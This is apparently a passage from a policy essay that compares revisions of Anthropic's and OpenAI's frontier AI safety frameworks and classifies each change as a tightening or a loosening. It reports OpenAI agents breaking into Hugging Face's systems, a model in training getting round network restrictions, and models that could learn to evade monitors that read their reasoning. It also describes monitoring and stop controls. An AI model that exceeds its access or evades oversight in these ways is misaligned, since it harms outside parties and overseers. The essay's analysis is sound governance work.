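| Who decides | Board no longer approves tests in advance (2.0) | Trust approves outside reviewers (3.2) |
| Disclosure | Fewer employees see unredacted reports (3.4) | Regular Risk Reports (3.0); redactions disclosed (3.4) |
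| Conditions for stopping | Pledge replaced with narrower promises (3.0) | None |

Version 3.0 alone makes the series as a whole substantial. The four revisions after it took only four and a half months, and together they are major but probably not significant, because they kept its structure and main assumptions.

Adding up the revisions reveals more about the policy's individual characteristics. Anthropic has mostly become stricter about what it tells people and who reviews it, and looser about what it must do when a model is dangerous. The latest few revisions alone give a more favourable impression because they added powers for the trust and rules on redactions.

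The threshold for AI research shows how a series of clarifications can change which models a threshold covers. Anthropic added it in version 2.0 and split it in version 2.1, so that the lower level covered a model able to automate the work of an entry-level researcher. A model that could do that work but couldn't replace senior staff or double the pace of progress would have crossed a threshold in 2025 but would not cross the one in version 3.4. Anthropic might still have to analyse its potential for sabotage if it had enough access to sensitive systems. The company has acknowledged that adding an earlier threshold may be sensible, which would restore some of what the rewrite removed.

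## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: the 2025 revision and the 2026 rewrite

OpenAI calls its safety policy the Preparedness Framework. It published the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 in April 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a rewrite, after its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By early December OpenAI had described many new safeguards in blog posts but had apparently not published a version 3.

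### What changed in April 2025

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This threshold is much higher than the one in California's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Applying these criteria changed the list of risks.

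| Risk | First version | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Part of "model autonomy" | Tracked separately |
| Long-range autonomy and self-replication | Part of "model autonomy" | Research category |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research category |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Removed |

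OpenAI studies the risks in a research category but sets no High or Critical thresholds for them.

The first version had four levels of danger, and version 2 keeps only the top two. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, for instance by helping people with basic technical training make known biological weapons. It is Critical if it creates a kind of threat with no precedent.

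OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a High model. A Critical model needs them during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. Until OpenAI has specified those safeguards, it must "halt further development".

OpenAI also changed how it judges safeguards. It used to rerun its capability tests on a model with the safeguards switched on, an approach it now calls flawed. Under version 2, staff write a report that lists the ways a deployment could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each, and the evidence that the safeguard works. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the report and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Revisions to the framework go through the same process.

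OpenAI's main stated reason for the revision was that its models had so far been too weak to cause severe harm even without safeguards, but that this would soon change. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it expected safety to depend increasingly on "the right real-world safeguards".

### Sorting the 2025 changes

The translated tests give different answers for different parts of the revision.

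| Group of changes | Class | Loosening? |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion removed | Major | Yes |
| Nuclear, radiological and autonomy risks moved to research | Major | Yes |
| Separate thresholds for AI self-improvement | Major | Possibly |
| Low and Medium levels removed | Disputed | Yes |
| Safeguards against misaligned models used internally | Major | No |
| Repeated tests replaced with a written case | Significant | Yes |
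| Safety drills given lower priority | Major | Yes |
| Clause on other developers added | Major | Yes |

The removal of persuasion attracted the most attention. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) led with the news that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI replied in effect that persuasion doesn't meet its definition of severe harm and mostly needs society-wide solutions. It pointed to its rules against using its products for political campaigning and to its investigations of influence operations. Those measures mainly deal with misuse after release, whereas a tracked category can delay the release itself, so the change loosens the framework even if OpenAI's reasoning is right.

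The self-improvement thresholds are harder to label. A model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024. Such a model needs stronger security but no additional safeguards before release. One way to reach Critical is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold for AI research, by comparison, involves a twofold speed-up.

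The clearest tightening concerns misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI now requires safeguards against misalignment before it uses a model with High cyber capabilities internally on a large scale. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called this much better than the old version's single sentence on alignment and found the new structure more sensible, but considered the misalignment safeguards inadequate. Because OpenAI hadn't specified how much assurance a safeguard must provide, it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

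That criticism concerns the written case for safeguards, which is the best reason to call the whole revision significant. A repeated test at least produced a score, whereas senior staff must judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk. OpenAI's explanation also supports calling the revision significant, because OpenAI concedes that it would soon be unable to assume that weak models are safe. The revision isn't substantial, since most of the capability tests remained useful and a dangerous result still made safeguards compulsory.

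### The clause on other developers

Section 4.3 of version 2 covers the possibility that another company releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires for that kind of risk, on three conditions:

- the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges it;
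- OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the other company's, and it shares information to support this claim.

The argument for the clause is that a safeguard achieves little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. How little depends on the other company's safeguards. Suppose a rival's safeguards stop 60 percent of attempts to get help with a weapon and OpenAI's stop 99 percent (both figures are invented). An attacker who tries each model once, with independent chances of success, gets help from at least one of them about 41 percent of the time:

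1 − 0.60 × 0.99 = 0.406

If OpenAI lowered its own figure to 61 percent, it would still be more protective than its rival, but the attacker's chance would rise to about 63 percent:

1 − 0.60 × 0.61 = 0.634

The condition on overall risk should rule this out. If the rival had no safeguards, the attacker would already succeed every time, and OpenAI's adjustment would make no difference in this simple model. The clause is therefore most defensible when the other system is unprotected and easy to obtain. It is much harder to defend when the other system is only somewhat less safe, and the requirement to stay ahead of the rival then offers little protection by itself.

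Adding the clause changed the policy, because without it a High model needs the full safeguards whatever competitors do, and under version 2 it might not. The clause isn't itself an exception, since OpenAI didn't decide that any particular safeguard is unnecessary by adding it. It is more like the paragraph of section 21.101 that allows exceptions than like an exception the FAA has granted.

Using the clause would be closer to granting an exception, but a broader one than the FAA's, because the FAA considers one standard for one changed design, while OpenAI could lower its requirements for a whole area of risk. The clause has no end date and doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival improves. An adjustment that large would be a second revision and should be classified as one when it happens. In one respect the clause is better than FAA practice, since OpenAI must announce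 an adjustment, whereas the FAA decides on exceptions without first inviting public comment.

OpenAI's position in late 2026 suggests that it would find the confirmation difficult. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company cited a costly pause in its own training as the kind of decision it has to make without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. It proposed shared standards so that more cautious companies wouldn't be disadvantaged. The clause would be needed much less if such standards existed and were enforced, but OpenAI left the question of enforcement open.

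Under version 2, OpenAI could also reach the same result without announcing an adjustment. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, one factor it considers is the baseline risk from other companies' models. None of the three conditions applies to that judgement, so OpenAI could take competitors into account in an ordinary release decision. Anthropic's version 3.0 gives competitors a larger role, because their conduct helps to determine whether Anthropic must delay at all.

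### What OpenAI has published since August 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, attributed the need for a new approach to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a model called Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks. OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this a rewrite and reported OpenAI's view that the measures were part of a broader tightening, not simply a reaction to the breach.

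OpenAI had already put several of the measures into practice:

- It isolated untrusted code, including code its models write, and separated riskier work from the internet so that one compromised component wouldn't be enough to get out.
- It required automated monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its Sol model uses tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
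- It expected staff to pause the activity behind a top-priority alert if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.
- It required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

OpenAI had previously focused its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first model in Critical, its most dangerous category. Version 2 of the framework was still in force, and it did not specify the safeguards such a model needed. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it had not promised to.

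More detailed practices for reinforcement learning followed on September 29. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that they didn't cover internal or external deployment and that OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The company said it was working towards safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, but doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

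OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, finally covered research, internal use and public release together. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* summarised two of its disclosures. After a model in training got round network restrictions on September 20, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It also built a system that can halt a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a stop command.

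OpenAI's practices now cover training as well as release, but it has not yet updated its framework to match. Its *Safety* page lists an updated set of rules for model behaviour and several reports among its posts from October 7 to November 9, but no new Preparedness Framework. Nearly everything OpenAI has described tightens its practice, though nobody outside the company can tell whether the rewrite will also loosen something.

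OpenAI (2026) added to the difficulty in May 2026 by publishing a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet legal requirements in California and Europe. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the two texts together describe the company's practices, and that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. California's duty to justify a material modification therefore probably applies to the companion document, as it does at Anthropic. The European code requires signatories to address harmful manipulation, so the companion document may also restore part of what OpenAI removed when it dropped persuasion.

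### Fixing an unsafe condition

In aviation, an event like the Hugging Face breach would lead to an airworthiness directive requiring a fix. The breach happened during testing and involved an unreleased model, which undermined the idea that serious danger begins at deployment. Version 2 addressed danger before release to some extent, but most of its requirements for High models depended on deployment.

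Right after the incident, OpenAI paused its advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, much as a regulator might have ordered. It then examined each workload before letting it resume. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quoted Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that staff couldn't proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, "as long as it takes".

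The difference is that OpenAI itself identified the unsafe condition, designed the correction and decided that it was good enough. In November it gave four outside organisations access to check parts of its work. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, one of them, METR, will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. That is close to an independent test of the fix, although the published arrangements don't appear to give METR the power to withhold approval.

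Researchers interviewed for Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the access fell well short of the "employee-like access" that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The messages matter because an assessor who sees only the new controls can't easily learn which old problems those controls leave unsolved.

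California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth before safety. These are allegations, but a court could eventually compel a correction, which no reviewer of the framework can do now.

### Whether a stronger policy should have to wait

The August measures are all major under the translated test, because they change which safeguards OpenAI must apply and to which models. A version 3 that extended the framework to all of training would probably be significant as well, since the incident disproved an assumption behind version 2. A significant revision can make the policy stricter throughout.

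Such a revision needs checking for the same reason a stiffer wing spar does. For example, OpenAI's training guidelines recommend against letting automated graders read a model's step-by-step reasoning and penalise bad intentions, because the model could learn to evade the monitors that rely on that reasoning. A company that adopted this grading to strengthen its oversight would be less able to see what its models are doing.

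Strong safeguards also have drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the monitored work. With a fixed amount of computing, the company could do about 17 percent less of that work (1 ÷ 1.20 = 0.83), which includes some safety research. OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads to the new environments first, which suggests that the pause had delayed some of them too.

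None of this justifies making a stronger safeguard wait for a review. If a review takes 60 days, delaying a tightening until it ends leaves a known gap open, whereas delaying a loosening keeps the old protection in place. A better rule would let a tightening take effect at once and require the full review afterwards, within a fixed period. Any activity that depends on the new safeguard should still wait. If OpenAI wants to resume training a dangerous model because its new monitoring will catch misbehaviour, the monitoring can start immediately, but the training should resume only after someone has tested the monitoring.

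Aviation regulators can similarly treat a required safety fix more leniently than other changes, as EASA does with simple fixes, but the fix still needs approval. A developer that corrects a dangerous fault could likewise avoid rejustifying its whole policy, provided somebody checks the correction.

### Where careful classifiers would disagree

OpenAI said it removed the Low and Medium levels because they had played no part in running the framework. If so, the deletion didn't affect any test, safeguard or release, and a reviewer could reasonably classify it as minor. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical post on LessWrong, conceded much of this but argued that the lower levels had helped people compare models and think about how dangerous each one was. A reviewer who counts what outsiders learn about a model would call the deletion major. The second view fits the translated test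 better because disclosure is one of the test's seven characteristics, though the loss is small if OpenAI still publishes the underlying results.

Specifying safeguards for Critical models is harder to classify. Version 2 requires a halt only until those safeguards are specified, and *Path to Astra* has a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require. The new standard seems to deserve the loosening label and an outside review, even if the safeguards turn out to be excellent, because OpenAI decided what would end the halt when it already had a model it wanted to release. Someone could argue that nothing loosened because OpenAI met a condition it had set in advance, much as an aircraft maker passes a test, but an aircraft maker doesn't write the test after building the aircraft.

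They could also disagree about whether OpenAI has revised its policy since 2025. Someone who reads only the framework would find nothing to classify, while someone who reads the blog posts would treat sentences beginning "we now require" as major revisions. Practice can also weaken without a change in the text. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

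An aircraft manufacturer can't leave this uncertain, because any departure from the type design counts as a change. The blog posts are better treated as major changes in practice that OpenAI hasn't yet made part of its policy. They may protect people just as well as formal policy would, but OpenAI could withdraw them with another post, without the Safety Advisory Group review that revising the framework requires.
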